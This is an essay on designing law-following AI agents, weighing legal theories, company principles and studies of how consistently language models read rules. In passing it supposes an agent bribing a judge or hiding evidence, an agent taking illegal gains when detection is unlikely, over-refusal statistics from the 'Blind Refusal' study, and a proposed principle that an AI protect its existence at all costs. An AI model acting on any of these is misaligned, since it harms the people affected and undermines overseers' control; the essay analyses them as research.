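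O'Keefe and colleagues explain the contrast with two ideas from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him. Hart described the "internal point of view" of people who accept the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents should behave as if they took Hart's point of view. That settles what attitude an agent should have to the law, but not how it should find out what the law is, because a Dworkinian can accept legal rules in the same spirit as a positivist.

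If a developer gives its agents ethical limits instead of legal ones, people may ask whose ethics they are. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of "1943 German soldiers", and many critics concluded that such products reflected their makers' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate source of limits, at least in a republic, because elected representatives make it and independent courts review it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that law comes from a "small set of well-specified authoritative sources", such as constitutions, statutes and case law. This description suits positivists but doesn't commit anyone to positivism, because Dworkin's interpreters start from the same materials.

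This proposal does not give law absolute priority. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about murder than about jaywalking, and they give most importance to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They would also let an agent run some legal risk, and they doubt that it should "never" do something it predicts is illegal. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls legal compliance a "superordinate design objective" of the proposal, which makes it sound rather stricter than it is.

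The weight of law also depends on what the agent does. O'Keefe and colleagues are surest about agents that exercise government power, and unsure about most others. Suppose a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine to make an example of him, and he permanently loses some of his sight. He can sue her, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue. The threat of a lawsuit therefore can't deter the agent as it does a human warden, so designers have to make the agent law-abiding from the start.

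*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2026) calls law a "lower bound" to which designers can add other ethical limits, whereas Lawfare presents law-following as an alternative to such limits. The difference matters if a hospital's director tells the agent that handles admissions to turn away the man with the burst appendix. Anyone who counts the Hospital Act as law has to call this order lawful. An agent limited only by law would carry it out, but one that treats law as a minimum could also have an ethical rule against it. O'Keefe and colleagues allow such a rule, since they deny that law has to be the only limit.

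### Human law for AI agents

These writers all mean existing human law, although it doesn't treat AI systems as having legal duties. Kolt and colleagues would have an AI system follow the rules that would bind a human in its place. For example, it would not make fraudulent claims in an advertisement, whether or not the law of fraud covers AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues want to change the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights.

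Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents are subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal status. A founder might use one agent for market research, another to design a prototype and a third to write an investor pitch. Between them, the agents could break a website's terms of service, infringe intellectual property and mislead the investors, just as human staff could.

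Human law often refers to what somebody knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues consider one solution, a parallel set of offences that leave out the mental element. They call one of them "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk that works much like Chalmers's subscripts. They also say that policy need not reflect the metaphysical truth about AI minds, provided it protects life, liberty and the rule of law. The philosophical question they set aside here is about minds rather than law.

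Designers also have to choose which country's law the system should follow. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the place where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user is. If the hospital rents an agent that runs on servers across the border, where no Hospital Act exists, this choice determines whether the agent may admit the man.

### Two companies' rules

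Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having an AI system judge their outputs against a list of written principles, called a constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an early version under which the system should choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". The principle doesn't specify how strong this preference is. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original constitution of 2023 also took principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave little guidance on what to do when its values conflicted. They report that in the revised constitution of 2026, Anthropic no longer incorporates such legal texts and tries to address conflicts between values.

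OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec. In 2025 it included a rule, "Comply with applicable laws", that models "must not engage in illegal activity". It also ranks rules in a "chain of command", but Kolt and colleagues think this leaves difficult questions about which values should come first.

On its face, OpenAI's rule about illegal activity puts law above anything a user might want. It gives law far more weight than Anthropic's early principle did. Neither passage defines "illegal", perhaps because people seldom disagree about whether fraud or drug dealing is illegal. But a positivist and a filter theorist would disagree about whether a hospital's agent breaks OpenAI's rule by admitting the man.

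### When the law is unjust

Suppose the doctor, unlike the director, tells the agent to admit him. A law-following agent has to refuse if the Hospital Act is one of the laws its designers told it to follow. In a preprint of the article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to stop authoritarian governments from using such agents for repression. The agents could prevent acts of resistance, or report dissidents if a statute required it. In an autocracy, they write, the design may promote "rule by law" instead of the rule of law. They leave the problem to future research.

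The problem can also arise in a democracy. The parliament that passed the Hospital Act followed its constitution and may well have been elected, in which case the argument from legitimacy seems to favour the Act. Designers could leave the Act off the list of laws the agent must follow. They could also let the agent take the legal risk, or let it reason morally, which O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out. Any of these would get the man admitted, but the proposal contains no guidance on when to use them.

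Treating law as a minimum doesn't help here. An additional ethical rule can make an agent refuse things that the law allows, but this agent needs permission to do something that the law forbids. If it follows the Act and also has a rule against abandoning patients, it will disobey both the director and the doctor, and the man will stay where he is. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow "appropriate" legal rules, by which they mostly mean rules that democratic institutions have made through legitimate processes, so they could say that the Hospital Act is not appropriate. But they count the choice of laws among the questions that researchers still have to answer.

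Kolt wants AI systems to comply with existing laws and respect the legal values that sustain legitimate institutions. These aims diverge in the case of the Hospital Act. If Dyzenhaus is right that such statutes violate law's own principles, an agent could refuse to apply the Act out of respect for legal values. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them. If so, existing law will become less and less of an independent check on what they do.

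### When the law is unclear

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss unclear law at more length. They first consider letting an agent rely on its own legal judgment. The agent might then reach very unorthodox conclusions, which could destabilize the legal order if many agents acted on them. It might also conclude that the law has no answer in some cases.

They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, because this ties its judgment to a human authority. Someone can adopt this policy without believing that law is only what courts will do. But many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court, and with those rules the agent faces the same difficulty as the president with her treaty.

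Another problem is that a capable agent could influence the court. If it planned to bribe the judge or hide the evidence, it could correctly predict that it would win. O'Keefe and colleagues want to exclude such predictions. They compare the agent to an American federal court that has to guess how a state's highest court would rule. The federal court should not base its guess on the fact that the judge with the deciding vote takes bribes.

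Courts would also gain a new kind of power, because if every AI agent followed the latest ruling, one eccentric judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents start before a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as another design choice. They list options including textualism, which keeps to the words of a statute, and purposivism, which looks to its aims. Suppose the doctor wants the agent to order painkillers for the man and book an ambulance to take him across the border. A textualist agent would consider whether painkillers are "treatment". A purposivist agent might refuse both requests, because parliament wanted such patients to go without help. An agent that used Dworkin's method would look for the reading that best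 justified the country's law as a whole, and would probably book the ambulance.

Kolt and colleagues mention Dworkin's approach as a possible model for AI reasoning. They doubt that current systems can do the moral reasoning it requires, but expect them to improve.

### What designers can borrow from a theory of law

Nicholas Caputo, a lead author on that survey, has written two papers that use legal theory differently. He mainly asks how lawyers get from a general rule to a decision in a particular case. AI developers have the same problem, because principles like "be fair" or "do what is good for humanity" are at least as vague as statutes.

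*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) starts with Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is in the settled core of the word "vehicle". Roller skates are in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word doesn't settle the matter and a judge has to use discretion. Each decision becomes a precedent, and over time the precedents show what the rule covers.

He also draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose account of law he likewise treats as positivist. Sunstein observes that people with incompatible reasons can still agree on how to decide a case. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and thinks it helps people with different values live under the same law.

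Caputo applies both ideas to projects in which members of the public choose principles for an AI system. After someone chose a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the person would mark those that matched what they meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but judged similar examples in the same way. Caputo says this still needs testing. He worries that a model would mostly generate typical examples, which do little to clarify the penumbra. He also accepts that examples may not resolve disputes about higher values, which theorists such as Dworkin put at the centre of law.

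The paper calls its framework positivist, but it borrows little that is distinctive of positivism. Hart's account of core and penumbra explains how to apply a rule, not what makes the rule law. A nonpositivist could follow the whole procedure without changing her view of what law is.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026, first written in 2024) compares AI models to judges. The training data correspond to precedent, a user's prompt to a new case, and the model's answer to the ruling. When several rulings fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them by appealing to justice or principle. Developers likewise train models on principles so that they don't simply give the most probable answer. This is close to Dworkin's account of interpretation, so Caputo matches Dworkin with Anthropic's training method. He matches Sunstein with methods that have AI systems reason from decided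 examples.

The comparison explains principles better than it explains precedent. A judge follows an earlier decision because a court with authority made it, whereas a model follows a pattern because it was common in its training data. That pattern may be a mistake that thousands of people repeat online, which has no authority. Developers can correct for this, but they then have to decide which texts should count, as courts do by ranking one court above another.

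Caputo defines jurisprudence as the study of how judges should decide cases. He thinks the dispute between positivists and Dworkin's followers was essentially about whether values should guide those decisions and, if so, whose. In Liam Murphy's terms, this is a question about adjudication, not about the grounds of law. Positivists also let judges turn to morality when the law doesn't settle a case, so they could accept Caputo's advice about AI models.

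### Who takes a position?

| Work | How much weight it gives law | Theory of law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early constitution (passage quoted above) | Prefers responses that are further from illegality | Sets a weight without a theory |
| OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025 (rule quoted above) | Forbids illegal activity | Sets a weight without a theory |
| *Law-Following AI* | Puts important laws above instructions, but tolerates some legal risk | Sets a weight, and uses Hart only to describe an attitude |
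| Kolt and colleagues | Treats law as a minimum | Leaves the matter open on purpose |
| Kolt | Asks for compliance with laws and respect for legal values | Leaves the matter open, but expects AI to challenge existing theories |
| Caputo, 2024 | Mainly concerned with how to apply rules | Adopts ideas from Hart and Sunstein |
| Caputo, 2026 | Mainly concerned with how to apply rules | Adopts ideas from Dworkin and Sunstein |

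Kolt and colleagues come closest to claiming that designers can avoid the philosophical dispute. They call their approach to law "ecumenical" and say they draw on Hart, Dworkin and Raz without trying to resolve the tensions between them, because they want broad agreement on the project. This is in effect a proposal for what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. A positivist and a Dworkinian can both want AI systems to refrain from fraud. Such agreement is a good reason for a survey not to take sides, but it does not show that an agent would behave the same way whichever theory its designers held.

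### What the tests measure

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test of law-following before a government could use them in sensitive work. When they wrote, they found it unclear how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems obeyed the law. The figures they cite measure legal ability rather than obedience. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 applied rules correctly to facts 82.2% of the time. The language models in that study recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time.

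Kolt and colleagues say that, with few exceptions, more recent evaluations have the same limitation. They test how well AI systems do legal work, not whether the systems obey the law while doing something else, such as writing advertisements. A high score on a test of legal ability is no evidence that an agent is law-abiding, because an agent also needs to know the law to be good at helping someone break it.

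Researchers could tell the two apart by offering an agent a profitable but illegal way to complete a task and varying how likely it was to get caught. A henchman would take the opportunity once the risk was low enough, while a law-following agent would generally refuse whatever the risk. Fraud would be a suitable test case, since nobody doubts that it is illegal. To test how an agent treats something like the Hospital Act, researchers would first have to decide whether admitting the man or refusing him counts as passing.

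## Does setting the weight let designers avoid the dispute?

Designers who want to leave open what law is can defend this with an argument that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Once we know the social facts and the moral facts, we know what an AI system should do.
2. Whether we also call a particular rule "law" makes no difference to what the system should do.
3. So designers can ignore the dispute about law and need only decide how much weight the system should give to legal facts.

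Both premises are plausible. If a positivist and a filter theorist agree about how parliament voted and how wicked the Hospital Act is, they can also agree about what a hospital's agent should do. A follower of Greenberg can accept the premises too, but he still has to find out what the law is, because on Greenberg's view learning all the moral facts includes learning what people owe each other because of each statute, and that is the law.

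The conclusion goes further than the premises, which are about someone who knows every relevant fact in every case. Real designers can foresee few of the cases an agent will meet. They have to give it a general instruction that includes a weight, and the agent has to work out what the weight applies to.

Designers can deal with part of this problem by stipulating that "law" means, for example, the published text of a country's statutes, the rules its courts would enforce, or whatever follows from the best justification of its past decisions. This is Chalmers's subscript gambit, and it works as well here as in other disputes. A Dworkinian who buys an agent built on the first definition may object that its makers are wrong about what law is, but he can still predict roughly what the agent will do. The designers no longer have to decide which definition is right, but they still have to choose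 one to use, and sometimes that choice determines what the agent does.

### An ambiguous statute and no court

Suppose a Patient Records Act forbids hospitals from disclosing a patient's records to outsiders without the patient's written consent. An AI agent manages one hospital's records. A doctor in another town writes that one of the hospital's former patients has just arrived unconscious, and asks which drugs he is allergic to. Nobody is likely to sue whatever the agent does, so a court will probably never rule on the matter.

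Read literally, the Act forbids the agent to answer, since an unconscious man can't sign anything. On its morally best reading, the Act protects patients from people who might misuse their secrets, and permits the agent to answer. The country's courts have usually kept to the words of privacy statutes, so a court would probably hold that the Act forbids answering. The agent puts the chance of that at 80%.

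The designers have given legal prohibitions a weight of 10. The patient's need gives the agent a reason of strength 6 to answer. If the agent goes by what a court would do, it multiplies the weight of 10 by the probability that a court would find the answer prohibited.

| What the weight applies to | Weight against answering | Reason to answer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The literal text | 10 | 6 | Refuses |
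| The morally best reading | 0 | 6 | Answers |
| A court's probable ruling | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 6 | Refuses |

The agent acts the same way in the first and third rows only because the courts are fairly predictable. If the chance were 50%, the weight in the third row would be 5 and the agent would answer.

Designers might try to make the choice of reading unimportant by lowering the weight. At a weight of 5, the agent answers on all three readings, because its reasons for answering have a strength of 6. But it would also break a clear statute whenever it had equally strong reasons to do so. Let *W* be the weight of a prohibition and *R* the strength of the reasons for doing the forbidden thing. If *W* is less than *R*, the agent acts on *R* whatever the statute means. If *W* is greater than *R*, the agent holds back if it finds a prohibition and goes ahead if it doesn't. So when two readings differ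 on whether a statute forbids something, the choice between them matters exactly when the weight is high enough for a prohibition to stop the agent.

Designers can choose a reading without choosing between positivism and its rivals. A positivist might want the agent to use the morally best reading because she trusts the agent to handle emergencies that the drafters forgot, and a Dworkinian might want it to keep to the text for reasons like Jiménez's. But the two would still have to argue about how far patients should be able to rely on the words of the Act and how much deference an elected parliament deserves. Greenberg appeals to such considerations too, so the designers need most of his argument even though they can leave out his conclusion about law.

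If designers write only "follow the law", they leave the whole dispute to the agent. Like the states and presidents that Murphy discusses, the agent has no court to rely on. An agent that reasoned like a Dworkinian would answer the doctor, while one that took the text to be the law would refuse.

Designers also can't stipulate what "law" means when someone else chose the word. Suppose a statute requires hospitals to use only agents that obey the law, or a developer's contract with a hospital promises such an agent. The developer's private definition doesn't settle whether it has kept its promise. The developer is then in the position of a judge who has to apply a constitutional rule as worded.

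### How steadily do language models read rules?

A stipulated definition is only useful if the agent applies it consistently. Most current agents run on language models, and some judges have already asked such models what words mean. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. Asking for *the* ordinary meaning overlooks the word's ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that "landscaping" can refer to changing how land looks, maintaining what grows there, or modifying the environment.

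The simplest way to test a model's consistency is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 American appeals in which one judge dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three other models which side should win, 20 times each in identical words, with the settings that should produce the least randomness. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

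These were leading models of 2024, and the judges had disagreed about every case. We can therefore learn little from the figures about how often a current agent would waver over plain theft. But the Records Act, like those cases, raises a question with respectable arguments on both sides.

Suppose a model finds a prohibition in the Act in 14 runs out of 20. If agents using this model at 20 hospitals get the doctor's question, on average 14 will refuse and 6 will answer, although they all have the same instruction and the same weight. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 would change nothing, because the six have found no prohibition to apply it to. The designers could have each agent run the question many times and follow the majority answer. That should make the agents agree more often, but they could still all be wrong.

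A model's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions only reversed "yes or no" or added a "not". The model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in just 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

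That result is less bad for an agent built today than it sounds. Fourteen of the models were open and mostly small, and three of these gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. GPT-4, the only commercial model in the study, reached the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. Even so, under the most favourable scoring, its answers to the plain question matched the majority view of human respondents only 83% of the time. Always guessing "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

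*JudgeSense* (2026) suggests that newer models still have some of this weakness. It had 25 models evaluate material on general, non-legal tasks, and compared the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of repeating it. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did almost everywhere, so random variation doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Purushothama and colleagues worry that anyone with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. A judge who consults a model chooses her own words, but an agent takes many of its words from users. If the out-of-town doctor asks whether anything in the Act prevents an answer, the agent may reach a different conclusion than if she asks whether the Act permits one.

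### Does it help to name a method?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an instruction that includes a method of interpretation. The researchers turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 56 rules and asked five open models whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others about more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, at least one model disagreed with the others about more than 85% of them.

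The researchers then told the models to read the five most disputed rules using one of twelve methods adapted from those lawyers use, including a narrow reading that resembles textualism and a broad one that resembles purposivism. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly so, when they were given no method. Giving them one usually reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the methods did. The choice of method also changed verdicts on the same conversation. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the verdicts models reached without a method matched the broad reading more often, by a margin that varied with the model and the rule.

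These rules are vaguer than most statutes, so real statutes might produce less disagreement. But the experiment supports the designers' decision to stipulate a reading, because an agent without a stipulated method still reads the Records Act in some way, and that way may change when its developer replaces the underlying model.

Other evidence suggests that the default reading is fairly stable and much like an ordinary person's. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan tested 13 models with short stories about simple rules. In one story, a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. A blind man's guide dog breaks the letter of this rule but doesn't defeat its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the opposite.

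Both text and purpose affected the judgments of the models and of 115 human participants. This held for new stories that the researchers wrote after the first four models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. In a second experiment, the researchers gave four newer models different general instructions and reversed the rating scale. The text still had a larger effect than the purpose under every variation, and the models' average ratings remained close to the human ones, with a median correlation of about 0.91.

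This is compatible with the less encouraging results, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Nunes and colleagues also varied the instructions around the question, not the question itself, and a rule about dogs is shorter and simpler than an insurance policy. Their results suggest that an agent told only to "follow the law" would probably give some weight to both the literal text and its purpose. The request for the man's allergies is like the guide dog case, because answering it breaks the letter of the rule without harming its purpose. Designers who have stipulated the literal text should therefore check that the agent applies it in such cases.

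The best results for language models come from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. Differently trained models tended to agree. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time.

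That experiment had a hidden term to find, but the drafters of the Records Act may never have thought about unconscious patients. If so, no missing clause exists, and a model could only predict what they would probably have written. A model that relies on what is normal may also miss an unusual rule that a parliament enacts deliberately. Arbel and Hoffman cautiously suggest that their method might extend to statutes.

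### Counting a reason twice

An agent that uses moral judgment to read a statute, and then weighs the statute against moral reasons, may count the same reason twice. Suppose it starts from an 80% chance that the Records Act forbids an answer. The prohibition then has a weight of 8 and outweighs the patient's need, which has a strength of 6. But the agent also reasons that a humane parliament would not have wanted to leave an unconscious man without help, so it lowers the chance to 40%. The weight of the prohibition falls to 4, and the agent answers. It has used the man's need first to reduce the weight of the prohibition, and again as a reason weighed against it.

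This isn't always a mistake. Smoke is evidence of a fire and is also bad for the lungs, and someone deciding whether to leave a building can consider both. Similarly, a Dworkinian may think the man's need is both evidence of what the Act requires and a reason to help him. It becomes a mistake if the designers chose the weight of 10 by asking how great a patient's need must be before an agent should break the Act. They have then already compared the need with the Act, so an agent that also uses the need to weaken the Act will break it too readily.

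The same thing can happen with unjust laws. Suppose an enactment has an injustice of 7, and the agent subtracts this from the usual weight of 10, leaving 3. If it then also treats the injustice as a reason of strength 7 to disobey, it will disobey, since 7 is more than 3. If it had counted the injustice only once, it would have complied, since 10 is more than 7.

Designers can avoid counting moral reasons twice, but they still have to choose how the agent reads statutes. The agent could read them without moral judgment and weigh all the moral reasons afterwards. Or it could let moral reasons shape its reading, then do what the statute requires without weighing them again. The first plan leads the agent to refuse the doctor, and the second leads it to answer her.

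The first plan may also be hard to carry out with models that take a rule's purpose into account by default. Designers could check for this by changing only how ill the patient is. If the agent's account of what the Act forbids also changes, the patient's need is affecting how it reads the Act.

### Who judges the injustice?

Many designers will want an exception for enactments as unjust as the Hospital Act. They can put it in the definition of "law" or in the weight, and the agent will do the same thing if everyone agrees how unjust the enactment is. Either way, somebody has to decide whether the Hospital Act falls under the exception.

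If that is left to the agent, it has to recognise the injustice and then act differently because of it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar 2026) tested something close to this. The researchers generated 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules made by governments, employers, landlords and others, and sent them to 18 configurations of language models without special instructions. Some of the rules were just and properly applied. In the other cases, the rule was indefensible, its maker had no authority, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception.

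The models gave usable advice in 24.6% of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience, compared with 4.2% where it did. Many of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, which might explain a refusal, but the models still declined 59.6% of those that didn't. More than half of the refusals discussed what was wrong with the rule, though this is probably an overestimate, because human reviewers found that the automated judge reported such discussion too often. Grok 4 helped more often in both kinds of case, in 58.0% of those where the rule didn't deserve obedience and 33.5% of those where it did.

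Nobody had told these models to make an exception for unjust rules, and advising a user is different from acting on her behalf. A clear instruction might change the results considerably. But the study gives designers reason not to assume that an agent will disobey an enactment just because it can explain why the enactment is unjust.

The researchers also needed a way to judge which rules were unjust. They wanted only obvious cases, so they had a language model assess whether a "politically moderate, impartial observer" would immediately agree that the rule was unjust, and they discarded any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Two human reviewers later approved 98% of a sample of 200. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it leaves out contested rules, and the members of parliament who voted for the Hospital Act would presumably dispute that it is unjust.

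The designers' best reply is that the agent can use a public standard in place of its own moral judgment. They could tell it to give no weight to any enactment that clearly violates a particular human rights treaty. The states that signed the treaty would then have done most of the judging, and both a positivist and a filter theorist could accept the arrangement. It should handle the Hospital Act, since refusing people medical treatment because of their religion is a clear violation. The agent would still have to interpret the treaty, and words like "inhuman" raise the same questions of interpretation as the Records Act. It would also give full weight to wicked laws that the treaty doesn't cover. These limits may be acceptable for an agent that acts without supervision, and when someone is available, such as the doctor with the patient in front of her, the agent can also ask.

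### Who may set the weight?

Citizens may object that the designers have no right to make these decisions. A clerk who gives a statute less weight than parliament intended affects the people he serves, but a company that does so affects every hospital that uses its agent, which is not far from amending the statute. Giving the law too much weight can also do harm. Pattison and colleagues point out that people have long exchanged advice about unjust or absurd rules in public forums. If people start asking language models instead, and the models refuse, that advice may become harder to find.

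He and colleagues compare how companies write principles for AI systems with how legislatures make law. Voters can remove legislators, courts can review statutes, and later readers can use the public record to understand them. The companies' principles have no comparable safeguards. Anthropic did once ask about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles, and they submitted more than 1,100 statements. Some contradicted each other, and one was "The AI must protect its existence at all costs". Anthropic's staff then had to filter and reword the results.

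Kolt and colleagues likewise complain that companies often choose their principles without enough public scrutiny. The legitimacy of democratic law is a good reason to give it considerable weight, but designers can't determine from that whether the weight should be 10 or 20 when a patient's life is at stake. Statutes very rarely specify how great an emergency must be before people may break them. Designers therefore have to set the weight using their own judgment, which the appeal to democratic law was supposed to replace.

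The designers can reply that they cannot avoid setting a weight. An agent that obeys every statute whatever the consequences gives law an enormous weight, and one that ignores statutes gives it none. Employers also decide how much legal risk their staff may take, and people accept this even though employers aren't elected. The designers can publish their definition of "law" and the weight they give it, let hospitals adjust both within limits, and change either if a legislature requires it.

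This reply is partly convincing, because somebody has to choose the weight and a published choice is easier to contest than a hidden one. But publishing the number won't be enough, because people can't tell from a weight of 10 whether the agent will give the doctor her answer. They would also need to know how the agent reads statutes, and the experiments suggest that they couldn't fully learn this from a written description of its method. It would be more useful to publish what the agent does in a large set of test cases like the Records Act, including versions that differ only in wording.

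A legislature could also take the decision away from the designers, for example by requiring agents to follow the literal text of its statutes without exception. In most democracies that would answer the complaint about authority quite well. But the parliament that passed the Hospital Act could also pass such a statute, and the designers would then have to decide how much weight to give it.
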